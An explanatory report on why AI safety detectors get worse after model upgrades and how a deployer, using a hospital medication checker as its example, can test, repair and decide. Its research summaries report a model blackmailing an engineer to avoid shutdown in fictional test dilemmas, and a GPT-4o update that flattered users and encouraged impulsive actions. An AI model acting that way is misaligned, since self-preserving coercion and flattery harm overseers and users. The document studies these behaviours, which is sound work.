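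Even the remaining losses may not mean that knowledge has been erased. Harmon and colleagues point out that the answer may still be stored in the model but no longer appear in response to the same prompt. For instance, a model specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue writing code, which makes the answer hard to extract.

Supplying the facts helps separate these possibilities. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes that if two versions differ only in knowledge, the performance gap should close once both receive the same facts. The hospital could put the relevant dosing table in the prompt for both versions. If the new version then catches the errors it had missed, it probably lacked the facts or couldn't recall them. If it still misses them, the problem is how it applies the facts.

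If the provider trained the new version from scratch, it hasn't strictly forgotten anything, but it may have learned less about some subject than the old version did. Providers rarely say whether this is the case, and the result for the hospital is the same either way. *CapTrack* (2026) notes that most studies of forgetting test only a small part of what matters in real use, so there is little direct evidence about safety detection.

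### Safety training that doesn't carry over

Providers train each new version to be safer, but whether this also makes it a better safety detector depends on what the training consisted of. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments aimed at stopping Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

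Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios that closely resembled the test and in which an AI behaved well. This lowered the misconduct rate on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios this close to the test didn't improve the model's results in separate automated audits of other situations.

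A quite different set of material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, matched the gain on the test with about 1/28 as much text. It also improved the audit results. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

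Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on scenarios like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, judges more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the opinion of people who study the models closely, but Kutasov and colleagues show that better training material can make a large difference.

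All of this concerns the model's own behavior. Similarly, a provider could train a model to respond well to users in crisis without making it better at spotting a crisis in someone else's transcript. The new version would then do much better on cases that resemble the provider's published tests and no better on the rest. The deployer can check for this pattern by scoring the two groups of cases separately.

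Poor transfer alone can explain why performance doesn't improve, but a fall in performance needs another cause. Laubrock deliberately produced such a fall. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data made it better at judging whether a human or an AI wrote newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages, the same training made the model tend to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than the AI ones, and changing the threshold can't fix a reversed ranking. The harm came from applying what the model had learned about news to a different kind of text.

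### Smaller models and routing under a newer name

A newer model may be smaller than the one it replaces. A deployer may move to a cheaper tier, or the provider may serve some requests with a different model from the one the deployer chose. Size can matter more than release date, as it did in the grader tests on MiniMax and Qwen3.

A smaller model's performance should drop most on difficult cases, such as an overdose that only becomes apparent from a kidney result two pages earlier, and least on obvious ones. Routing should make performance less consistent, with some replies unusually short or quick. A deployer can log the model name returned with each reply, the reply's length and the response time. To rule out size as the cause, it can compare models of the same tier, as Lou and colleagues did with their graders.

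Without such a comparison, this explanation is often a guess. In 2023 many users suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save on computing, which OpenAI denied. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the prime-number study contained no evidence for the suspicion, and Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote it, confirmed that the team wasn't making that claim. People may also notice more of a model's limits the longer they use it.

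### More reasoning before the answer

Newer models often reason at length before they answer, sometimes by default. This usually raises accuracy, but it can make a detector worse when the deployer can tolerate very few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models on recognising unsafe text and on recognising answers that their source documents don't support. They ran each model with and without reasoning and set the threshold so that at most 1% of the harmless cases raised an alarm.

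At that threshold, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained for safety detection caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At its ordinary threshold, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones.

Performance fell because reasoning pushed most of the model's probabilities close to 0 or 1, including those for cases it got wrong. Without reasoning, many had been moderate. In one example, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. To avoid flagging a safe text with a score that high, the deployer has to raise the threshold so far that it also misses most of the unsafe texts.

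The researchers found the same rise on average across many false alarms. That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because they selected only cases that ended in a confident mistake. Comparing results with and without reasoning on the same texts gives much stronger evidence.

The type of score matters as well. These are the shares of unsafe texts that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, caught at a 1% false alarm rate:

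| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated by the model | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning helped when the model stated its own confidence, but the stated scores were still worse than label probabilities without reasoning. On several datasets, the stated scores caught nothing at this threshold. Both kinds of score ranked the texts similarly overall, but models tend to state only a few round numbers, which gives the deployer few places to set a threshold. A hospital that loses access to log probabilities in an upgrade could therefore see detection get worse at strict thresholds even if the new model is just as good.

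There were exceptions. On one set of questions about Covid-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's catch rate at the 1% threshold from 26.6% to 70.6%, because the model already made so few false alarms there. The gap also narrowed at false alarm rates of 3% and 5%. The models had at most 70 billion parameters and date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger models may make fewer confident mistakes.

The study turned reasoning on and off within the same model, which gives good experimental evidence of the effect but doesn't show how often upgrades cause it. Moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could cause it, for example, because Opus 5 turns reasoning on by default. To check, the hospital can run the new version with reasoning off or set low and compare the results at the false alarm rate it uses, since comparing accuracy could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

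### A changed output format

A new version may find the problem and report it in a form that the parser can't read. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 50 easy programming problems and asked for the code only. They submitted each reply to an online judge, first as it stood and then with any extra text removed:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, reply as it stood | 52% | 10% |
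| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, reply as it stood | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4 had become better at programming, but most of its programs failed the study's test because it now wrapped them in markers that format code for display on a web page. The first version of the study reported only GPT-4's lower score, and Narayanan and Kapoor criticised it for not checking whether the code was correct.

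Much smaller changes can have the same effect. When the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets, but it capitalised the answer, as in "[Yes]". A hospital parser that looked for "[yes]" would have recorded almost every flagged letter as clean.

Format changes can also improve scores in ways that have little to do with ability. In a system that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The March version found the right answer in at least some cases but didn't put its replies in the format the software required.

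A change in format is the easiest cause to confirm. The missing flags should appear in the saved replies, and a parser that tolerates small deviations should recover most of them. If it doesn't, the hospital can rule out the format and check other causes.

### Labels that contain the old version's mistakes

Sometimes the new version is better and the answer key is wrong. This can happen when the labels come from the old detector's own work. Suppose pharmacists checked every letter that the old version flagged, and the hospital labelled all the others as clean. Of the 50 real errors, the old version had flagged 45, so the other five now count as clean letters. A new version then catches 48 of the 50, including those five:

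| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True sensitivity | 90% (45 of 50) | 96% (48 of 50) |
| Sensitivity by the hospital's labels | 100% (45 of 45) | 96% (43 of 45) |

The new version has cut the missed errors from five to two, and it has flagged five overdoses or other mistakes that nobody had noticed. These five count as new false alarms under the hospital's labels, and sensitivity measured against those labels has fallen by four points.

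Labels can favour the old version in less obvious ways. A pharmacist who sees a confident flag from the old version may accept it even when it is wrong, and the new version is then marked wrong for correctly not flagging that letter. If an older model drafted the labels and people only skimmed them, the labels will include any quirks that model shares with the old detector.

If wrong labels explain the decline, a blind recheck of the disputed letters should overturn many of the new version's apparent mistakes and few of the old version's. The arithmetic above is certain, but using it to explain a particular decline is conjecture until someone does that recheck. Cortico's audit of its medical benchmark suggests that wrong labels can be common enough to hide a real improvement.

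## How to repair a detector that got worse

A repair can only restore what the new version can still do. If the new version recognises the medication errors but flags too few of them, lowering the threshold may be enough. If it ranks the letters differently from the old version, or gives nearly all of them the same score, no threshold will bring back the old results.

### Three ways a score can change

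In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang describe a model's score for a case like this:

score = g(w · z + b)

The variable z is the model's assessment of the case on several criteria, such as soundness and evidence. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b raises or lowers every total by the same amount, and g turns the total into the number the model reports.

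If only b changes, the origin shifts as described earlier, and the deployer can calibrate by converting the old scores or moving the threshold. A change in w alters the order of the cases. Two cases that used to share a score can now get different ones, so no conversion of the old scores will predict the new ones, and the deployer has to rescore everything with the new version. If g becomes nearly flat, very different cases get the same score, and the deployer should withhold the new version unless a different prompt or setting fixes the problem.

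Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of open models on 348 research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals and identified their defects. The prompt stayed the same throughout.

| Upgrade | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Gap between clean and flawed proposals (standard deviations) | Extra change in the top 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
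| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 1.00 → 3.92 | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 14 points |

The last column shows how much more the upgrade changed the list of top-scoring proposals than rerunning the same version did.

Qwen's scores mostly shifted together, whereas Gemma's upgrade changed how it ranked proposals, and the new ranking was better. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, and its scores matched the reviewers' soundness ratings more closely than the other five models' scores did. A hospital should therefore use its labels to check whether a new ranking is better before trying to undo it.

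Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores could no longer distinguish most of them. It still wrote a specific rationale for each one, and it listed slightly more defects in flawed proposals than in clean ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), though that comparison covers only 24 proposals. A version that fails at one task can still work at another. On 48 short Python programs, half of them with a planted bug, the same version worked almost as well as its predecessor, with a gap between clean and faulty code of 1.50 standard deviations, compared with 1.66 before.

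The researchers also ran their test for missing knowledge, giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal. This closed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and irrelevant facts in the same format did at least as well. But the facts touched on only about 5% of the known defects, so a medication checker might still benefit from a dosing table, which bears directly on its errors.

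The study graded proposals and code but did not test any safety detectors, so applying its three categories to detectors is an inference. However, the categories follow from how scores work in general, so the remedies for them should carry over better than the study's numbers.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a short audit before the new version scores anything important. Both versions repeatedly score a few dozen cases, some known to be clean, some known to be flawed and some ordinary. The deployer then asks three questions in order:

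| Question | Warning sign | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the scores lost resolution? | More than half the cases get the same score, or clean and flawed cases differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new version |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Rescore, or keep the old version |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions fall on opposite sides of the threshold in more than 10% of cases | Calibrate |

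About 24 cases were usually enough when both versions worked properly. The mix of clean and flawed cases matters more than the total number. When eight cases were drawn at random, 62% of the draws didn't allow a comparison between the two kinds.

The second question is too strict. In all four upgrades where the researchers measured this, including two that they treat as cases for calibration, rankings agreed less across versions than within them. So the hospital should ask how much less they agree, and whether the new version's ranking fits the labels worse than the old one's.

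The first question also needs adapting, because most hospital letters are clean and a good detector would give most of them the same low score. The hospital should use a set with about as many faulty letters as clean ones. It also needs numerical scores from both versions, since FLAG and OK alone can't show any of this.

The researchers set the limits in the table partly by convention, and did so after seeing some of their data. They then tested the audit on the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The newer model was stricter but still separated clean from flawed proposals well, so they calibrated it. On 220 other proposals, calibration cut the two versions' disagreement about which to accept from 33% to 19%.

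### Resetting the threshold

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists can tolerate false alarms on 10% of clean letters. The hospital runs the new version on 500 clean letters that aren't in the test set, sorts them by score and sets the threshold so that the detector flags the top 50. It then checks how many errors the detector catches at that threshold on separate faulty letters.

The 500 letters are only a sample, so the true false alarm rate could be between about 7% and 13%. With 100 letters, it could be between 4% and 16%.

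These letters should resemble the ones the detector will be used on, including borderline cases. Zhang and Yang first fitted a conversion between Gemma 3's and Gemma 4's scores on 24 selected proposals. When they applied it to other proposals, the average gap widened from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. Gemma 3 had scored all the selected proposals between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to show how the two scales relate. When they used 80 randomly drawn proposals instead, the conversion removed at least two thirds of the average gap in 77% of trials for Qwen but only 23% for Gemma, whose two versions ranked the proposals differently.

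A new threshold can restore the old balance between missed errors and false alarms, but if the detector ranks a letter containing an overdose below most clean letters, any threshold low enough to flag it will also flag most of the clean ones.

### Rewriting the prompt

A new prompt helps most when the old one stops a capable model from reporting what it finds. Telling Claude Opus 4.8 to "be conservative" can have this effect, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* gives the same warning about Opus 5. If the deployer wants the model to report and filter in one step, Anthropic suggests replacing words like "important" with a concrete threshold, such as any bug that could make a test fail. A hospital could replace "report serious dosing errors" with "report any dose above the listed maximum".

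Flores and Vijay (2026), writing for CodeRabbit, advise removing conservative wording from prompts and filtering afterwards, but the evidence for this remedy is weaker than the advice suggests. They compared Opus 4.8 with the company's usual mix of models on 100 code changes. Opus 4.8 produced 29 critical findings and 81 major ones, compared with 35 and 119 for the usual mix. They suspect that Opus 4.8 took conservative prompts too literally.

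But minor findings and nitpicks roughly doubled, and a model that obeyed an instruction to report only serious problems should have cut those first. Opus 4.8 may instead have rated the same problems as less severe. If so, the remedy would be to lower the severity cut-off. Testing the model on the same code changes with and without the conservative wording would help settle this, but Flores and Vijay don't publish figures from such a test.

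A rewritten prompt can also improve one score while worsening another. The two automatic prompts that raised correctness for Casey and colleagues also raised the share of "I don't know" replies from 2.1% to 6.4% and 7.5%. That may be worthwhile for a call centre, but in a hospital whose parser treats everything except FLAG as clean, each "I don't know" could hide an error.

### Splitting a vague instruction into checks

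Newer models often follow instructions more closely and infer less. Tripathi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, unlike the older GPT-4-32k, didn't put results in order when a user asked about a trend "over time". It also missed conditions that a question only implied. The team replaced its short prompt with a list of explicit rules and worked examples, which made the failing tests pass.

The hospital could replace its request for "dosing errors" with questions about whether each dose exceeds the maximum, the units make sense, a child's dose fits the child's weight, the dose suits the patient's kidney function, and any of the drugs interact. It should also say that the checks apply to every drug in the letter, because Anthropic warns that Opus 4.8 doesn't automatically extend an instruction from one item to the next.

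This can recover errors that the model is able to recognise but no longer looks for. It has three drawbacks:

- **False alarms add up.** If each of five independent checks wrongly flags 2% of clean letters, together they flag 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.
- **The list may be incomplete.** A model that follows it literally may ignore an error of a sixth kind, so the prompt should end with an open question about anything else that looks unsafe.
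- **Some models handle checklists badly.** In the relevance-judging study, a rubric helped GPT-5 Mini, but Qwen 3 matched only 15% of the human grades with one.

The hospital should ask for a short reason for each flag, not the model's full reasoning. Opus 5 may refuse a prompt that asks it to write out its reasoning, according to Anthropic, and a refusal would mean another missed letter.

### Changing the output scale

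When nearly all scores are the same but the written answers still differ from case to case, the hospital can try a different kind of output. It could count failed checks, ask for separate ratings of confidence and severity, or describe what each score means.

Small changes to the wording of the scoring instructions can partly repair a detector. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the instructions for Mistral-Small 3.2, the share of the 48 audit proposals that received the same score fell from 90% to 65%, and the gap between clean and flawed proposals rose from 0.24 to 0.92 standard deviations. But the scores were still much less spread out than the old version's.

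A new scale can't help if the newer version assesses the case differently. The researchers had another model compare the two versions' rationales wherever a score had moved by at least one point. For Qwen, 46% of these pairs made essentially the same assessment and differed only in the number. The share was 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Nobody checked these comparisons by hand, so they are rough, but they suggest that most of the score changes came from different assessments.

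If the problem is the format of the labels, the deployer can restrict what the model can return. Anthropic recommends "structured outputs", which force a reply into a set form, or a field that accepts only the listed labels. This prevents unreadable labels but doesn't correct wrong ones.

### Sending selected cases to the old version

While the old version is still available, the hospital could use the new one for most letters and send the rest to the old one. This is worthwhile only if it repairs more than it breaks:

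net gain = lost catches repaired − new catches given up

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. In the three upgrades it highlights, the better of two risk signals caught 29% to 40% of the negative flips, which are questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong. But the old model also got some of the returned questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. Only one of the three upgrades showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of 164 programming problems. The researchers also chose the signal after seeing the results, so a deployer should expect worse results.

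A hospital may do better with a simple rule based on its own test. If new letters confirm that the new version is worse at children's doses, the hospital can send every letter about a child to the old version. This rule needs no prediction about individual letters, but it works only for a loss the hospital has already found and can describe.

### Running both versions

In the earlier test on 200 faulty letters, both versions flagged 152, only the old one flagged 18, and only the new one flagged 20. If the hospital runs both on every letter and acts when either flags a letter, it catches 152 + 18 + 20 = 190 of the 200 errors, or 95%.

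The false alarms add up too. Suppose that on 1,000 clean letters the old version raises 100 false alarms and the new one 80, and that 50 of these are on the same letters:

| Rule | Errors caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version only | 170 (85%) | 100 (10%) |
| New version only | 172 (86%) | 80 (8%) |
| Flag if either flags | 190 (95%) | 130 (13%) |
| Flag only if both flag | 152 (76%) | 50 (5%) |

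If 5% of 10,000 letters contain an error, the either-flags rule catches 475 of the 500 errors, compared with 430 for the new version alone. It also raises 1,235 false alarms instead of 760. The pharmacists check 520 more letters to find 45 more errors, or about 12 extra letters per extra error. That seems clearly worthwhile for fatal overdoses, but it may not be for missing stop dates.

The hospital may be able to get part of this gain without the old version. It should also test the new version alone, with a threshold that gives 13% false alarms, and the new version run twice, counting a flag from either run. If one of these catches nearly 190 errors, the old version adds little.

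A two-version detector costs roughly twice as much to run, and the hospital has to maintain a second prompt and parser. If the hospital rents the old version, it can use the detector only until the provider retires that version. A model from another provider could replace the old version, but the hospital would have to measure the overlap in errors again.

### Training a version to keep old correct answers

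Researchers have also tried to prevent negative flips while training the new model. *Positive-Congruent Training* started from the observation that two image classifiers with the same design and the same 78.3% accuracy disagreed on 10.4% of images, only because their training had started from different random values.

Its main method, focal distillation, adds a penalty during training when the new model's output differs from the old one's. The penalty is larger for examples that the old model got right:

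penalty = (α + β if the old model was right) × difference between the outputs

On a large set of images, this cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many models cut the flips further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many parameters.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to language models fine-tuned for a task. The method trains a small add-on to the new model, called a compatibility adapter. Where the model being trained already predicts the next piece of text correctly, it learns to match the new version, and elsewhere it learns to match the old one. This reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

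*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to preserve an image classifier's margin, which is how far the right answer scores above the others, on categories it already knows. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) trains a model for text and images to decline unanswerable questions while limiting how many correct answers it loses.

These methods require access to the model's weights, so a platform that fine-tunes its own open guard model could use them, but a hospital that rents its model can't. The platform would need correct labels for the training examples, because copying the old model's output on every example would also preserve its mistakes.

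### Testing the repair on fresh cases

Once the hospital has read the 18 letters that the new version lost and changed the prompt to recover them, it can no longer use those letters to test whether the repair works. The same applies to the rest of the test set if the hospital used it to choose between repairs.

Luck alone can make a repair look good. Suppose the hospital tries ten equally good prompts, and any two give different results on 10% of the 200 faulty letters. On average, the best of the ten will look about 2.4 points better than it is, which is about half of a five-point margin.

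Adding more test questions doesn't solve this if the team tunes on them too. Tripathi and colleagues drew up 110 more questions from real use, but their procedure reruns them after each revision until every question passes, so these are also used for tuning.

The hospital should therefore set aside a second group of letters before it starts and leave them unread until it has chosen one repair. The group needs clean letters, faulty letters like those the new version stopped catching, and faulty letters like those it still caught, because a prompt that makes the detector catch one kind of error again can make it miss another. The group must also be as large as the first test set if the hospital wants to apply the same margin. If the repair fails on these letters, the hospital needs another unread group to test a revised one.

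## Whether to deploy the new version

After testing the new version and fixing what it can, the hospital could keep the old version, replace it with the new one, run both, use the new version for only some letters, or stop automating the task. To choose, it first has to decide how bad a missed error would be.

### Pricing a missed error

In the first hospital example, the new version missed five more errors per 1,000 letters than the old one and raised 76 fewer false alarms. If one missed error is as bad as k false alarms, the five extra missed errors are as bad as 5k false alarms. The hospital therefore gains from switching only if 5k is less than 76, which means k must be below 15.2.

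If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to check and dismiss a false alarm, 15.2 false alarms take about two and a half hours. The hospital has to decide whether catching one more error is worth that much of a pharmacist's time. It surely is if the error is a tenfold overdose, in which case the hospital should keep the old version, but it probably isn't if the error is a missing stop date on a vitamin. Under Cortico's provisional ratio, which counts a miss as seven false alarms, switching would be the better choice.

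The break-even point also depends on how common errors are:

break-even cost = (share of clean letters × fall in false alarm rate) / (share of faulty letters × fall in sensitivity)

| Letters with an error | Extra misses per 1,000 | False alarms avoided per 1,000 | Break-even cost of a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 79 | 79 false alarms |
| 5% | 5 | 76 | 15.2 false alarms |
| 20% | 20 | 64 | 3.2 false alarms |

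If missing an error is as bad as ten false alarms, the hospital should use the new version in a clinic where 1% of letters contain an error and the old one on a ward where 20% do. This assumes that each version's sensitivity and false alarm rate are the same in both places. The hospital should estimate the share of letters with errors from its live letters, not from a test set with added errors.

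The same arithmetic covers some of the other options. Suppose that pharmacists who read every letter would find every error:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest option |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | No checking at all |
| 0.5 to 15.2 | New version |
| 15.2 to 171 | Old version |
| Above 171 | Pharmacists read every letter |

The lowest limit is the new version's 19 false alarms divided by its 40 catches. The highest limit comes from the 855 clean letters that pharmacists would have to read, in addition to the old version's false alarms, to find the five errors the old version misses.

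Running both versions could be better still. Suppose the new version catches two of the five errors that the old one misses, and seven of its 19 false alarms are on letters that the old one doesn't flag. Acting on a flag from either version would then catch two more errors than the old version alone, with 3.5 extra false alarms for each. Whenever the old version is better than the new one, running both would then be better than running only the old one, unless the second model costs too much to run.

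These limits are uncertain because the test had only 50 errors. If the new version missed seven errors that the old one caught and caught two that the old one missed, the 95% interval for the change in misses runs from about one fewer to 11 more. With 11 more, the two versions break even when a miss is only about seven times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that considers a miss ten times as bad therefore can't be sure which version is better, and it should test more faulty letters before it switches.

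### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that pharmacists act on every correct flag. About two thirds of the old version's flags are false alarms, and people who see many false alarms may stop reading flags carefully. If the pharmacists dismissed one in nine of the old version's correct flags, its 45 catches would fall to 40 and it would lose its advantage over the new version. The hospital can check how often pharmacists dismiss flags on letters that later turn out to contain an error.

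The problem is worse when errors are rare. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a study of software that detects blood samples filed under the wrong patient. When the researchers simulated a low error rate, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 1% to 67%, depending on the threshold. The software wasn't a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

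Fewer alarms can lead people to trust the system too much. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, warn of automation bias, where people defer to a system's output instead of checking for themselves. A pharmacist who finds that the new version's flags are usually right may start to treat every unflagged letter as safe.

Later checks by people reduce the harm from missed errors. If a ward pharmacist catches four out of five errors that the detector misses, only one of the five extra misses reaches a patient, and the break-even point rises to 76 false alarms per error that reaches a patient. But errors that are hard for a model to detect may also be hard for people, and staff who trust the detector may check less carefully.

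Weighting misses by severity can reverse the result. With the weights from the earlier example (10 for death or lasting injury, 1 for minor harm), two severe and three minor misses add up to 23. The switch would then be worthwhile only if a minor miss were less than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

A hospital may also decide that fewer false alarms cannot make up for certain errors. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose such a limit for AI dietary advice in *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*. Under their proposal, a credible severe failure with no effective safeguard would restrict the affected use until the developers had found the cause and retested, however good the average scores were. The proposal is untested, but a hospital could easily adopt a version of it, such as refusing to release a detector that misses any tenfold overdose the old one caught.

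The rule also doesn't account for who is harmed. The five extra misses might all affect children, while the pharmacists benefit from the 76 avoided false alarms. Liu and Liu cite a 2025 review in which 22 of 24 studies found demographic bias. They recommend measuring outcomes such as unsafe advice separately for each group, and deciding in advance how large a gap should trigger an audit. If only one group is affected, the hospital can send that group's letters to the old version, as with the children's doses.

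### Upgrading promptly or staying put

If the new version is better, delaying it lets through errors it would have caught. Suppose it would cut missed errors from five to two per 1,000 letters, and the hospital sends 2,000 letters a week. Each week of delay then means six more missed errors, or 78 over three months. A content filter that never changes may even become less effective as users learn which wordings get past it, and a new version may block some of those wordings.

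Providers also remove tools and settings used with an old version. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their tests there have had to move them. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface.

The case for keeping a validated version is that the hospital already knows what that version misses, the staff have learned to work with its flags, and the threshold and prompt fit it. Newer versions are better on average, but in the toxicity tests by Ma and colleagues, accuracy fell in most moves to a newer model. Every upgrade also takes experts' time and may bring a small loss in performance that the test is too small to detect.

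In the example above, if the new version is better, delaying the switch for two weeks of testing would lead to 12 more missed errors. Switching without a test to a version that misses five more errors per 1,000 letters would lead to ten more missed errors every week until someone noticed. It therefore makes sense to test each promising release soon after it appears, and to switch only if the results favour it. A security flaw that attackers are already using is a good reason to shorten the test, but not to skip it.

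### How long providers keep a version

A hospital that rents its model can freeze a version only for as long as the provider serves it. The providers' current policies differ most in what happens at the end:

| Service | Notice | Requests after retirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fail |
| Google's Gemini API | Recently from the same day to about four weeks | Go to a newer model |
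| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Usually fail |
| Microsoft Azure | At least two weeks before a new version becomes the default | Fail or go to a newer version, depending on the customer's setting |

The stated minimum notice doesn't always hold. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna, a small model, as the replacement for both, so customers who follow the advice will change model size as well as generation.

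The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In June OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor to GPT-5 and o3, but it now names GPT-6.1 Sol. A deployer that began testing in June may have spent months on a model OpenAI no longer recommends. Some customers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

Anthropic also publishes the earliest date on which each active model could retire, usually a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2 will stay available until at least 9 November 2027. A deployer can use these dates to plan its next evaluation, but the final notice may be short. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027. Cloud platforms run by other companies set their own retirement dates.

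Google's Gemini API gives the weakest guarantee. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and eight weeks later began sending every request for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September, Google told customers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated. But according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and since 1 December has sent requests for that model to the lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash.

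Naming an exact version in this service therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will keep using it. The service can reroute requests, which keeps the detector running on a model that nobody at the hospital has tested. Google Cloud, the company's separate platform for businesses, usually returns an error instead. The detector then stops, so the hospital finds out at once.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

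A provider can test an update in several ways and still have to withdraw it within days of release. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

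OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Most of the evidence before release was favourable:

| Check before release | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
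| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style |

When the numbers conflicted with the experts' impressions, OpenAI relied on the numbers. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

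The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and user trials look good. It planned an early-testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and outsiders can't check the internal test results. But the company had little reason to invent warnings that it then ignored. The hospital could easily make the same mistake with the new version from the first example. Pharmacists would probably like it because it interrupts them much less often, but they wouldn't see the errors it misses, so their approval would be very weak evidence that it's safe.

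### Rules on changing a validated system

If a detector counts as a medical device, its manufacturer may need a regulator's permission to change the model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers ask for that permission in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on how to do so for AI software.

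As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer with an authorised plan doesn't have to submit a new marketing application for each change the plan covers. StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the plan's three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and validating them
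- an assessment of their impact

Changes outside the plan still need FDA review. A plan is harder to write for a detector built on a rented model, because the manufacturer can't describe in detail a version that doesn't exist yet. The manufacturer can specify the test cases, the margins and the conditions for going back to the old version, but the FDA would have to decide whether to accept a plan that replaces the whole underlying model.

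Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Planning for model upgrades in the original assessment could therefore save work later. The Act takes effect in phases, so a deployer should check which duties already apply to its system.

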